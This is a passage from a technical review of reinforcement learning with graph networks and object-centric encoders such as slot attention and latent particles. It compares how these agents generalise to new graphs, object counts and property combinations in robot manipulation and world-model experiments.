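Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare graph networks with MLPs on large graphs in *GraphAllocBench*, but do not test transfer. Their agent plays a city planner who divides resources such as water and labour among competing demands. A graph connects each demand to the resources it needs. The user sets the importance of each objective, and a single policy must adapt to any setting. For small graphs they prefer MLPs, which learn faster and more stably. They also trained both kinds of network on three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands each,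 for 3 million steps per problem, with five seeds.

The MLP reads the whole allocation table as one list of about 10,000 numbers. The graph network with attention pooling had fewer parameters but reached 3.5 to 4.3 times the MLP's hypervolume, a measure that is larger when an agent's solutions are good and cover many different trade-offs. However, the MLP followed the user's priorities more faithfully. On a scale from 0 to 1 for whether an objective improves when the user gives it more weight, the MLP scored 0.82 to 0.87 and the graph network 0.54 to 0.70. Each agent was tested on the graph it had trained on, so these results don't measure extrapolation.

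In *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rashwan, Briggs and colleagues (2026) trained a graph-colouring policy on random graphs with 5,000 nodes. Each node selects a set of colours, earning reward for each colour and losing some when a neighbour selects the same one. All nodes use the same graph network and exchange messages with their neighbours. Performance on graphs with 10,000 nodes closely matched performance at the training sizes. This extrapolation test did not include a flat baseline.

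This is an easy kind of extrapolation. A node's choice depends mostly on its surroundings, and nodes in the training graphs have three neighbours on average. If the larger graphs have the same average, they mainly contain more neighbourhoods of a familiar kind, and Yehudai and colleagues found that graph networks generalise to larger graphs under that condition. A harder test used graphs of 1,000 nodes in which a few hubs have very many neighbours. The policy did better on these than one trained on such graphs from the start. Rashwan and colleagues suggest that hubs make training noisier and encourage policies that specialise in them.

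Both kinds of evidence exist for mobile phone networks, though they come from different experiments. As a phone moves, the network hands its connection from one cell to the next. Each pair of neighbouring cells has an offset, set in decibels, that makes phones switch earlier or later. A poor choice can overload one cell while its neighbour is idle. In *Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization*, Salvatori, Vannella and colleagues (2026) trained agents to set these offsets. Because an offset belongs to a pair of cells, they made every pair a node and joined two nodes if the pairs share a cell. The same graph network selects the offset at every node, using data about nearby cells.

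In a simulated network of eight cells, Salvatori and colleagues compared this design with two agents that set all offsets together. One was an MLP, and the other used a graph network to process the cell data but an MLP to produce the offsets. All three agents trained on some patterns of user movement and were tested on others. The agent with the shared graph network generalised best and the MLP worst. In the mixed design, the MLP that produces the offsets has separate weights for every position, which they believe limited its ability to generalise. The eight cells stayed the same throughout, so the experiment tested generalisation to new traffic, not to new graphs.

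The test on new graphs used a simulation of part of central Manchester, with the real positions and settings of 30 antennas. The agent trained on two districts in the north and was tested on a larger district in the south with a different layout. It generalised well there compared with rule-based methods, but was not compared with an MLP.

In *Projecting Latent RL Actions*, Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues (2026) generated 101 graph instances for each of seven problems. They trained flat and graph-based agents on either one instance or a varied fifth of them, then tested the agents on the remaining instances. The table shows scores for agents trained on just one of the smallest instances. A score of 0 means the worst solution found in a long heuristic search, and 1 means the best.

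| Problem | Padded list | Pooled graph | Score for each action | Nearest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tour of cities | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Minimum vertex cover | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Maximum cut | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Placing virtual machines | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a cyber-attack's path | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Setting link weights | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
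| Routing traffic | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The first two agents have one output for each numbered action. The padded agent reads a flat list, and the other reads a pooled summary of the graph from a graph network. The third combines this summary with a vector for each possible action and scores the actions one at a time. The fourth outputs a vector for an ideal action and takes the valid action whose vector is closest to it. All four can choose only valid actions.

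The padded list beat the pooled graph on five of the seven problems, probably because the pooled summary does not show which node has which number. The agent chooses an action by its number, but the summary is the same however the designer numbers the nodes. Zhou and colleagues' proof excludes actions identified this way. The agents in the last two columns avoid the problem because they represent an action by the nodes it involves.

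These two agents were not the best on every problem either. Scoring each action worked very well for tours, where an agent trained on varied instances reached 0.99, but badly for placing virtual machines, where there are many more actions to rank. It also becomes slow as the number of actions grows, because the network runs once for each action. Choosing the nearest action scored 0.70 on minimum vertex cover after training on a small instance but at most 0.03 after training on larger or varied ones, so its training was evidently unstable.

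The padded agents' scores need some caution. An agent that trained on a small instance never adjusted the weights for additional nodes, yet it reached 0.91 on maximum cut, so on some of these problems almost any sequence of valid choices probably scores well. On tours, the padded agents scored only about 0.05 higher on their training instances than on new ones. Even on the training instances they reached about half of the possible range, so they had not mastered the training task. Terranova and colleagues also tuned all the agents' settings on the tour problem alone and report each agent's best of five attempts per instance. They trained the graph network in advance to reconstruct graphs and then froze it, so its vectors were never adapted to the tasks.

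## Learning objects from images

A planning problem comes with a list of its objects, and the robots that stacked and pushed cubes mostly received the exact position of every cube. But a robot with a camera has to identify the objects from pixels. Labelling each object is expensive, so researchers usually train the encoder without labels, as part of an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct its input image. Most agents that learn objects this way use either slot attention or deep latent particles.

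### Slot attention

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, proposed a module that condenses the output of an ordinary image network into $K$ slots, often about ten. This output is a grid of feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each describing a small region of the picture. Each slot $s_k$ starts as a random vector and goes through several rounds of three steps, which *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) describes in detail.

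1. **Competition.** The module scores how well each region matches each slot. A softmax converts the scores of one region into shares that add up to one over all the slots.
2. **Averaging.** Each slot takes the average of all regions, weighted by its shares.
3. **Update.** A small recurrent network and an MLP combine this average with the slot's old value.

$$a_{nk}=\operatorname{softmax}_k\Big(\frac{W_Kx_n\cdot W_Qs_k}{\sqrt D}\Big)\qquad u_k=\frac{\sum_n a_{nk}\,W_Vx_n}{\sum_n a_{nk}}\qquad s_k\leftarrow\text{update}(s_k,u_k)$$

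Here $D$ is the length of the vectors in the comparison. Slot attention differs from self-attention mainly in the index on the softmax. In an entity transformer, the weights that one entity gives to all the others add up to one, and any number of entities can attend to the same entity. In slot attention, each region's shares add up to one across the slots, so a region that goes mostly to one slot contributes little to the rest. For example, if a region on a red cube has a score of 2 with the first slot and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 88% of it and the second 12%. The first slot's average moves towards the red cube's appearance, so that slot's scores with the cube's other regions rise in the next round.

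Slots group regions with similar features, without any definition of an object, so the groups match objects only if each object looks different from its neighbours. This works in simple scenes but often fails in photographs. DINOSAUR, a slot model used in several robot experiments, therefore reconstructs the features of a large pretrained image network instead of the pixels. In video, models can start each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, which helps each slot stay with the same object.

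### Latent particles

*Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles* (Daniel and Tamar, 2022) introduced particles, which are vectors that each have an explicit position in the image. In the second version of the model, each particle holds its position, width, height, depth and transparency, plus a few numbers for appearance.

1. **Proposals.** The model cuts the image into patches, and a small network picks one likely point of interest in each.
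2. **Positions.** An encoder reads the whole image and outputs positions for a fixed number of particles. Training penalises positions far from the proposals.
3. **Glimpses.** The model crops a window around each position, and another network summarises what the window shows.
4. **Redrawing.** A decoder turns each particle into a small picture and pastes it at the particle's position. The depth value decides which picture is in front where two overlap.

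A particle describes the appearance of one small window of the image, whereas a slot can combine regions from anywhere in it, so two separate cubes are less likely to end up in one particle than in one slot. But a particle may cover only part of an object. A robot arm takes several particles, and the policy has to learn that they move together. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) uses such particles in a learned simulator.

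### How errors in perception reach the policy

An encoder can merge two objects into one vector, split one object across several, or confuse one object with another. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, observed all three errors in a simulated task where a robot arm pushes coloured cubes to the places shown in a goal image.

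The merging errors came from slot attention. With one cube, the agent did equally well with slots and with particles. With two cubes, the slot agent succeeded about 0% of the time. The encoder often put both cubes in one slot, and the agent learned to push both to the midpoint between their goals, a reasonable policy when it receives one location for two objects. The researchers trained the slot model several times and kept the run that separated objects best, but no run separated the cubes consistently. Their particle model avoided merging because it had 24 particles, each with only four numbers to describe appearance.

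The particle model, which had only seen cubes, split longer blocks by representing each one as several cubes. Success with three objects fell from 92% to 40% when the blocks were twice as long, and to 3% when they were also twice as wide. Larger blocks also respond differently to a push, so perception may not account for the whole drop. With star-shaped objects, which the model redrew as cubes, the agent still succeeded 90% of the time, since the stars moved much like cubes.

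The order of the vectors does not affect a transformer, but the agent must still match each cube in the current image to the same cube in the goal image. Nothing in the particles links the two, so the policy has to rely on appearance. The particle model mapped unfamiliar colours to the nearest familiar one, such as brown to green. Two cubes of different colours could then look the same, or one cube could have different colours in the two images. Success was 38% with colours that were new to the policy alone, and 55% with colours that were new to the particle model too. Haramati and colleagues suggest that success depends more on which colours appear together than on whether the particle model was trained on each one.

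### Which tasks benefit from slots

*An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Yoon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of these encoders in reinforcement learning. It compared encoders that output one vector for the whole image, one per patch or grid cell, and one per object. Some encoders of each type learned from the agent's rewards, and others were trained beforehand on images. The pre-trained slot models were slot attention in two sizes, an older model called IODINE, and SLATE, which redraws the image with a transformer. Another agent received the exact state of the scene. Every agent trained for 2 million steps with three seeds.

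Four of the tasks used flat scenes of coloured shapes, which were simple enough for the slot models to separate the objects. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Slot models trained beforehand | Encoders without objects |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a blue square without touching other objects | Over 80% | Over 80%, except single-vector encoders trained beforehand |
| Push the blue square to a goal area | About 80% for SLATE, the others failed | About 80% for an image network trained with the agent, the others lower |
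| Reach the one object that has no duplicate | About 98% for SLATE | Below about 50% |
| Reach the one object with a unique colour or shape | About 98% for SLATE | Below about 50% |

Slots helped most in the last two tasks, where the agent must compare every object with every other to find its target. In the first two tasks, the target always looks the same, and an ordinary image network trained from rewards did as well as the best slot model. The ordinary network also learned the pushing task faster.

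The encoders with one vector per grid cell failed the comparison tasks, even though a transformer related the cells to one another. Zambaldi and colleagues' Box-World agent has the same design. Yoon and colleagues conclude that an image must be divided into objects, not just into parts. However, their cell-based agents may only have needed more than 2 million steps of training, since the Box-World agent learned slowly but mastered its levels.

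Good slots also needed a suitable network to process them. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the transformer that processed SLATE's slots with an MLP, success fell from 98% to 24% and 23% in the two comparison tasks, and from 79% to 3% in the pushing task. Success stayed high only in the reaching task, at 90%.

Agents with slots mostly kept their success rates when tested with more or fewer objects than in training, but in the reaching and pushing tasks the image network did so about as well. In the comparison tasks, the agents with slots and the agent with the exact state handled extra objects, while the other agents had not learned the tasks.

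Yoon and colleagues also tested agents on new colours, which is a harder test than recombination. New colours on the distractors made little difference in the reaching and pushing tasks, but in the comparison tasks, every agent that had learned the task got much worse. The agent with the exact state dropped from almost 100% to 30% or less, while most slot agents dropped less. The exact state gave each type of object as a number, and an unseen number carries no information about what the object resembles. A slot for a new shade can still lie close to the slots for similar shades.

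The fifth task used a simulated three-fingered robot that had to touch a blue object first. SLATE sometimes spread objects over several slots and did not capture the robot's finger accurately. The agent using it still learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with a holistic encoder. Perception errors can apparently be harmless when the policy needs only some of the objects.

### From three cubes to six with a camera

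Haramati and colleagues went further with count extrapolation in reinforcement learning. Two fixed cameras filmed the table, and the particle model converted each current image and each goal image into 24 particles. An entity transformer related the current particles to one another and to the goal particles, then chose how to move the gripper. They pretrained the particle model on 600,000 images from a robot that moved at random. The reward during training came from the cubes' true positions, but at test time the agent had only images.

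A baseline that used an MLP and a single vector per image learned to push one cube but learned nothing with two or more. The particle agent placed three cubes of fixed colours in 92% of attempts, and the same transformer given exact positions did so in 98%. Haramati and colleagues trained another agent on three cubes with colours drawn from a set of six, and tested it with one to six cubes.

| Cubes | All cubes in place | Average share of cubes in place |
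|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 96% | 98% |
| 3 (training) | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 72% | 91% |
| 5 | 57% | 88% |
| 6 | 40% | 83% |

Part of this decline occurs because success requires more cubes to reach their goals. If each cube had an independent 94% chance of reaching its goal, all three cubes would do so 84% of the time and all six 70% of the time. The remaining drop, from 70% to 40%, reflects worse handling of each cube in a more crowded scene.

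Agents trained on fewer cubes extrapolated much worse. In tests with four cubes, the cube farthest from its goal ended up an average of 0.05 units away after training on three cubes, 0.15 after two and 0.31 after one. The agent trained on one cube failed even with two, having never needed to take account of a second object. Similarly, Mambelli and colleagues' networks learned to ignore distractors only after training with them.

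The particle model had been trained on images with six cubes, so only the policy had to extrapolate in this test. In a harder demonstration, the goal image showed up to three cubes of different colours, and the table held four cubes of each colour, up to twelve in total. The agent gathered the cubes around the goal of the matching colour. Here both the policy and the particle model handled more cubes than in training.

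Haramati and colleagues also prove a bound on extrapolation. They assume that the true action values are an average over objects of attention-weighted sums, the same form as a simple attention network. Suppose the learned values are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the attention weights within $\delta$, for scenes with up to $M$ objects. With $k$ extra objects, where $k$ is less than $M$, the error satisfies

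$$|\hat Q-Q^*|\le 3\varepsilon+\frac{3(M+k)+2}{1-\gamma}\,\delta$$

The error can grow at most in proportion to the number of objects, and the measured average reward fell roughly linearly. But the bound is loose, and with $M=3$ it covers at most five cubes. With five cubes and the experiments' discount factor of 0.98, the last term is $850\,\delta$. Rewards in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so no action value can exceed 50, and attention errors of 0.06 are enough to make the bound uninformative.

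In a separate experiment, the agent learned without access to the true positions. Its reward compared the particles in the current image with those in the goal image, and success fell from 97% to 77% with two cubes and from 92% to 58% with three. Haramati and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the particles and to cubes hiding one another.

Pushing is also an easier skill than grasping. When Mattes and colleagues retested the transformer on stacking in 2026, it failed even with two cubes and their exact positions.

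### Successors that learn from recordings

*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues) extends the method. The agent learns from recordings of a robot that pushes, lifts and places three cubes. One part of the agent proposes intermediate situations, called subgoals, and another part acts to reach them.

1. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, produces several candidate subgoals from the current and goal particles.
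2. A value function estimates how far away each candidate is, and the agent discards those out of reach.
3. The agent picks the remaining candidate closest to the final goal, pursues it for a fixed number of steps and then repeats the procedure.

The table shows success from images, with and without subgoals, for agents trained on three cubes with four seeds.

| Cubes | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
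|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 48% | 77% |
| 3 (training) | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 12% | 38% |
| 5 | 4% | 19% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% |

The agent's success rate was about a fifth lower from images than from exact positions with three cubes, and almost two thirds lower with six. The particle model was trained only on the three-cube recordings, which may explain why the gap grew with more cubes. Two agents that represented each image as a single vector never succeeded with three cubes, so their results can't show whether they would extrapolate to more.

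The subgoals helped partly because they were simple, with each moving an average of 1.4 of the three cubes. When a transformer predicted a single subgoal directly, that subgoal moved almost all three, even though the transformer received the same separate entities. Dividing the scene into objects was therefore not enough to make the agent work on one object at a time. A network that predicts a single subgoal averages over the possible next steps, and the average of "move the red cube" and "move the blue cube" moves both a little.

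Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2025) had already combined particles with diffusion for imitation learning in *EC-Diffuser*. They trained a policy on demonstrations with three objects and tested it on four objects and on new shapes. In the 2026 comparison, the same method solved 45% of three-cube tasks when given exact positions but 0.3% when given images. The recordings used in that comparison did not show attempts to reach the test goals, which puts a method that imitates them at a disadvantage.

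### New pairings of shape and colour

In *3D-Aware Disentangled Representation for Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), Mun, Lee and colleagues withheld pairings of familiar properties from training, which none of the tests with extra cubes did. Their simulated arm pushes two objects to the places shown in goal images. In the main test, the objects had familiar shapes and colours in new combinations.

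The encoder combines several camera views into one description of the scene and applies slot attention to it. Training uses masks from the simulator to reserve one slot for the robot and one for the background, so the method needs some labels. The encoder then divides each object slot into blocks, each with its own update network and memory of typical values. After training, different blocks represented colour, shape, size and position. The decoder must redraw the scene from camera angles that the encoder did not receive, which encourages the slots to represent objects in three dimensions.

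The policy first pairs each object in the current scene with the most similar object in the goal, ignoring position. It then compares each pair block by block. The table shows success rates for this block policy and for the entity transformer of Haramati and colleagues, with three seeds.

| Test | Particles, entity transformer | 3D slots, entity transformer | Block slots, entity transformer | Block slots, block policy |
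|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 98% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| New pairings | 75% | 76% | 77% | 90% |
| New pairings, both objects the same colour | 39% | 41% | 68% | 84% |
| New colours | 42% | 70% | 58% | 83% |

All four agents mastered the training task, so the differences between them are in generalisation. With the entity transformer, the three encoders did about equally well on new pairings, and most of the gain came from the block policy. The encoder mattered more when both objects had the same colour and the agent had to tell them apart by shape. The particle and plain slot agents often confused them. Mun and colleagues did not include a holistic encoder, so the experiment compares object representations but does not test whether using them helps. The block policy also assumes that every object has exactly one counterpart in the goal, which is not true in Haramati and colleagues'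 sorting task, where each goal has four cubes.

The 3D encoder helped most clearly when the cameras moved. With familiar objects but new viewpoints, the particle agent's success rate fell from 98% to 6%, while the agent with the 3D encoder went from 97% to 95%. With a single new camera instead of three, it still succeeded 80% of the time.

### A matched comparison without actions

The best-controlled comparison of slots and holistic encoders tests perception alone. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl and colleagues trained models to answer questions about computer-generated images of three to six objects. They reserved 20% of all combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, for testing. In two of their three image collections, the easy, medium and hard training sets contained 80%, 40% and 20% of the combinations.

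The holistic encoders were two widely used pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP2. The object-centric version of each adds slot attention on top and learns to reproduce the network's features. DINOv2 represents an image with 256 vectors, while the slot version uses seven. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations for CLEVRTex, the collection where slots helped most. The answering model was a transformer with two or five layers.

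| Training set | DINOv2, two layers | Slots, two layers | DINOv2, five layers | Slots, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Hard | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

The slots led DINOv2 by a wide margin with the small answering model but only barely with the large one. Their lead was smaller in the other two collections, at most 1.6 points with two layers. With five layers, DINOv2 matched or beat the slots in those collections in every case but one.

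Fewer vectors also mean less computation, so Kapl and colleagues checked whether that reduction alone explains the result. They added a layer that shrinks DINOv2's output to seven vectors. This version did worse than the slots in almost every setting, so how the slots divide the image matters as well as their number. On the easy version of another collection, Super-CLEVR, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times the computation to match the slots and three times to beat them by 3.5 points.

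Variety in the training data had a larger effect than either encoder. Nearly every model did at least as well after training on about 16,000 images from the easy set, which has many combinations, as after training on all 40,000 from the medium set. Even a model given the true properties of every object scored below 80% on unseen CLEVRTex combinations after training on the hard set, compared with almost 100% after training on the easy set.

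### Robots that imitate demonstrations

Several studies by one group in Lyon compare the encoders on robots that learn from demonstrations, without rewards or exploration. The studies mostly change the appearance of the scene rather than the combination of objects, so they test a related but different ability.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained a simulated arm on 2,000 demonstrations per task. They compared SAVi, a slot model for video, with two holistic encoders, DINO and R3M. DINO never succeeded at any task. R3M had been trained on first-person videos. The table shows success at pushing a red cube to a target.

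| Scene | R3M | SAVi |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 88% | 69% |
| New colours on the distractors | 26% | 55% |
| New background colours | 70% | 60% |
| New distractor sizes | 76% | 56% |

R3M had learned the task better, so its collapse with new distractor colours is a failure to generalise. It remained ahead with new backgrounds and sizes. In a second task, lifting the cube to a set position, only SAVi succeeded, with success rates of 56% in familiar scenes and 44% to 51% in changed ones. Every policy failed at a third task, placing the cube in a bin. The SAVi policy often carried the cube above the bin but never let go, apparently because the cube already looked inside the bin from the single front camera. SAVi had an advantage over the other encoders because only it had been trained on images from these tasks.

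A larger comparison followed in the same year, in *Object-Centric Representations Improve Policy Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (Chapin, Dellandrea et al., 2025). It tested slot models against widely used holistic encoders in two simulated benchmarks and on a low-cost real arm. The paper reports that the slot policies coped better with new lighting, textures and distractors. On the real arm, which made ten attempts at each of five tasks, the best slot model succeeded in 35 of 50 attempts (70%) and the best encoder with a vector per patch in 25 (50%). Unlike the holistic encoders, the best slot model had also been trained on robot videos.

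The sequel, *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026), removes part of this advantage. It included a slot model trained only on ordinary photographs, which succeeded 48% of the time on a real Franka arm and beat DINOv2, the network it is built on, by 20%. Adding robot videos raised its success to 56%, but ResNet-50, an older, ordinary image network, did equally well. The slot policies' success again fell less when lighting, texture or clutter changed. Their main weakness was clutter so dense that several objects shared a slot, the same error that made slot attention fail with two cubes.

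The group also tried cutting objects out with a separate segmentation program and describing each with a vector of its appearance alone. The policy trained on these vectors failed to learn because they did not contain the objects' positions, which the robot needed to reach for them.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) comes closer to testing new arrangements, by evaluating imitation policies on a single task with objects and goals in unseen places. It separates the effect of dividing the image into slots from that of using more vectors, and finds that the improvement came from the slots. Like the Lyon studies, it involves no learning from reward, so it does not show whether an agent that must explore for itself would gain as much.

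## Object-centric world models

The agents in the previous section mostly map object vectors directly to actions. Other agents first learn a world model, a network that predicts the scene's next state after an action and usually the reward too. They can then practise on its predictions, so they need less interaction with the real environment.

A holistic world model, such as the widely used DreamerV3, compresses the scene into one code and predicts the next code as a whole. An object-centric world model keeps one vector $s^i$ per object. It predicts each object's next vector from the object's current vector, the action $a_t$ and the influence of the other objects:

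$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1}=\phi^v\Big(s^i_t,\;a_t,\;\sum_{j\neq i}\phi^e(s^i_t,s^j_t,a_t)\Big)$$

This is one round of message passing with the action as an extra input, so the same model can run on scenes with any number of objects. However, it assumes that the scene divides cleanly into objects, as the survey *World Models* (2026) notes.

Some agents train a policy on sequences that the world model generates, typically about 15 steps long. Others plan by comparing the predicted results of several action sequences. Either way, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so a small error in one object's vector can grow over the sequence.

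Object-centric world models go back to interaction networks, which Peter Battaglia and colleagues introduced in 2016 to predict the motion of physical objects whose states are given. OP3, published in 2019, learned its entity vectors from images and planned with them, but Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) point out in *Slot-MPC* that it relied on predefined high-level actions, so it did not have to control a robot's movements. C-SWM, from 2020, predicted object vectors with a graph network, and SlotFormer replaced the graph network with a transformer over slots in 2023. Researchers tested most early models on simulated physics, and only later ones on control.

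### Good predictions but poor grasping

In November 2025, Stefano Ferraro and colleagues tested whether representing each object with a separate vector helps a policy handle new combinations of properties. Their paper, *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, describes DLPWM, a world model built on latent particles.

1. **Encoding.** The model turns each image into particles.
2. **Prediction.** A second network predicts the next particles from the earlier ones and the actions.
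3. **Aggregation.** A graph network or a transformer combines the particles into one vector. The reward predictor, the policy and the value estimate each have their own aggregator.
4. **Policy learning.** After 50,000 training steps on recorded data, the policy starts to learn from predicted sequences, as in DreamerV3.

The researchers used two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm lifts a cube. In the other, it lifts a cube, a ring or an L-shaped block, each in red, blue or green. Seven of the nine pairs of shape and colour appeared in training, and the other two only in the test. The table shows LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, for predictions that run 15 steps ahead. Lower is better.

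| Images | Redrawn by DreamerV3 | Redrawn by DLPWM | Predicted by DreamerV3 | Predicted by DLPWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Seven familiar pairs | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Two new pairs | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed images more accurately than DreamerV3, but the two models predicted about equally well. DLPWM's predictions were slightly worse on new pairs of shape and colour than on familiar ones, though the difference is within the margin of error. DreamerV3's predictions were no worse on the new pairs. The test was easy, because every shape and every colour still appeared in training. Since DreamerV3, a holistic model, also passed, the test gives no evidence that separate object vectors are necessary for predicting new pairs.

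The policies differed more. The reward for lifting rises in stages as the policy reaches, grasps and raises the cube. With either aggregator, the DLPWM policy learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and it earned less reward than the DreamerV3 policy.

To find out why, the researchers examined 39 moments of contact between the arm and an object in ten episodes. The object's codes for position, size and appearance changed around each contact. Some change is correct, since the arm moves the object, but the codes began to shift in the ten frames before contact, when the arm was only close by. A particle describes a small window of the image, so an approaching gripper probably enters the window before it touches the object. The policy then receives unreliable information about the cube just when it needs to place the gripper's fingers precisely.

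The researchers present this drift as a hypothesis and did not test whether removing it would restore grasping. They suggest giving the policy a running average of each object's vector alongside the current one, to smooth out brief disturbances.

The researchers also trained with only two seeds and reported policy results only for cube lifting. No policy had to lift an object with an unfamiliar combination of shape and colour, so it remains unclear whether the approach helps control policies generalise to such combinations.

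### Models that improved learning

Other object-centric world models have matched or beaten holistic ones, but most of the experiments measured how fast agents learned their training tasks and how well they performed on them in the end.

In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built a slot-based model that trains its policy much as DreamerV3 does. Its transformer alternates between attention that relates a slot to its own past and attention that relates all the slots at one moment. The team trained it on eight robot tasks with three seeds. In four tasks the target is a red object or the reddest one present, and in the other four it is the object that differs from the rest. TD-MPC2, like DreamerV3, is a strong holistic agent with a learned model.

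| Task | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD with a holistic encoder | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target, average of four | 82% | 84% | 55% | 89% |
| Red target, pick up | 97% | 88% | 23% | 86% |
| Odd one out, average of four | 33% | 17% | 7% | 75% |
| Odd one out, pick up | 34% | 10% | 1% | 56% |

Slots helped most when the agent had to compare objects, as Yoon and colleagues had found for agents without a world model. DreamerV3 was better than SOLD at pushing and picking up a red object. Comparing SOLD with a version that uses a holistic encoder isolates the effect of the encoder, but that version did far worse than DreamerV3, which is also holistic, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of slots. The number of objects varied during training, but the main experiments did not test the agent on combinations or numbers of objects left out of training.

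SOLD also offers a second explanation for trouble with grasping. Its slot encoder first trains on videos of random movements, which almost never lift a block. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the encoder after this stage, blocks dissolved in the redrawn images as the arm lifted them. The problem disappeared when the encoder kept training on the agent's own experience. This is an example of the coverage requirement from the theory of learned objects, because the encoder needs to train on each object in every state it will later represent.

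OC-STORM, first released in 2025, starts from a few frames in which a person has marked the important objects. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2026) evaluates its learning speed on two benchmarks. The paper reports that OC-STORM clearly beat STORM, a holistic transformer model, on Atari games with limited training, and learned boss fights in the visually complex game Hollow Knight with less experience than earlier methods.

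ObjectZero combines slots with tree search. It searches with a learned graph network of the form given above, whereas Bapst and colleagues' planning agent used the true simulator. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov compared ObjectZero with EfficientZeroV2, the holistic agent it is based on, in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). The two learned about equally well on a reaching task and on lifting a block, with three seeds each. ObjectZero was slightly ahead of DreamerV3 on lifting, a task much like the one where DLPWM's policies failed to grasp, so object vectors do not always prevent an agent from learning to lift. ObjectZero differs from DLPWM in its encoder, planning and training, so it is unclear which difference mattered. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes a later agent that uses a transformer instead of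 the graph network and learns which object each action affects.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) presents STICA, which learns its slots during training without a separate first stage. Its policy estimates the probability that each slot matters for the decision and reduces attention to slots that are unlikely to matter. The paper uses "causality" to mean this kind of dependence, not a causal model of the environment. On eight navigation tasks filmed from the agent's viewpoint, STICA scored 12.4 on average, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3 and 8.4 for TWM, a holistic transformer model. On one of the simplest tasks, however, DreamerV3 scored 19.1 and STICA scored 13.6.

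Nishimoto and Matsubara also tested STICA with parts removed on two of the tasks. With the object-centric world model as the only new part, the agent was only marginally better than TWM. Using Transformers for the policy and value networks improved performance noticeably, and estimating which slots matter improved it substantially. Most of the benefit thus came from how the policy used the objects rather than from predicting them separately. They report no tests on unseen combinations of objects.

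### Planning towards a goal image

A learned model can also guide a robot without a reward. The agent turns the current image and a picture of the goal into slots, predicts where a sequence of actions would lead, and changes the actions to reduce the distance

$$J=\lVert \hat S_{t+H}-S_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2$$

between the predicted slots $H$ steps ahead and the goal slots. It carries out the first action or the first few, then plans again. The slots may come in a different order in the two images, so the agent may first have to pair each predicted slot with the closest goal slot.

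Spieler and colleagues applied this to four robot tasks. Their planner starts from actions proposed by a policy trained on a few demonstrations, then improves them step by step. The table shows success over 50 attempts per task.

| Version | Press a button | Pull a lever | Stack cubes | Fit a square nut on a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Without object-centric codes | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
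| Policy alone, without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Planning without the policy | 32% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Object-centric codes made a clear difference only in the two harder tasks. Planning improved on the policy by only three successes in stacking and two in fitting the nut, so the demonstrations account for most of the result. DINO-WM, a model that predicts 196 image patches instead of four slots, failed every attempt, but it had no demonstration policy to start from. It took about 145 seconds to plan each step, compared with less than half a second for planning on slots. Part of that difference comes from the search method, since planning on slots took four to five seconds with the same kind of trial-and-error search as DINO-WM. Spieler and colleagues describe the model's generalisation as strong, but the four tasks did not include new combinations of objects.

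Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, tested planning under unfamiliar conditions. They compared a slot model with DINO-WM and with LeWM, which learns a single code for the whole scene from scratch. In one task the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in the other a robot arm moves a cube. They trained each model on one version of the scene, then changed one property at a time.

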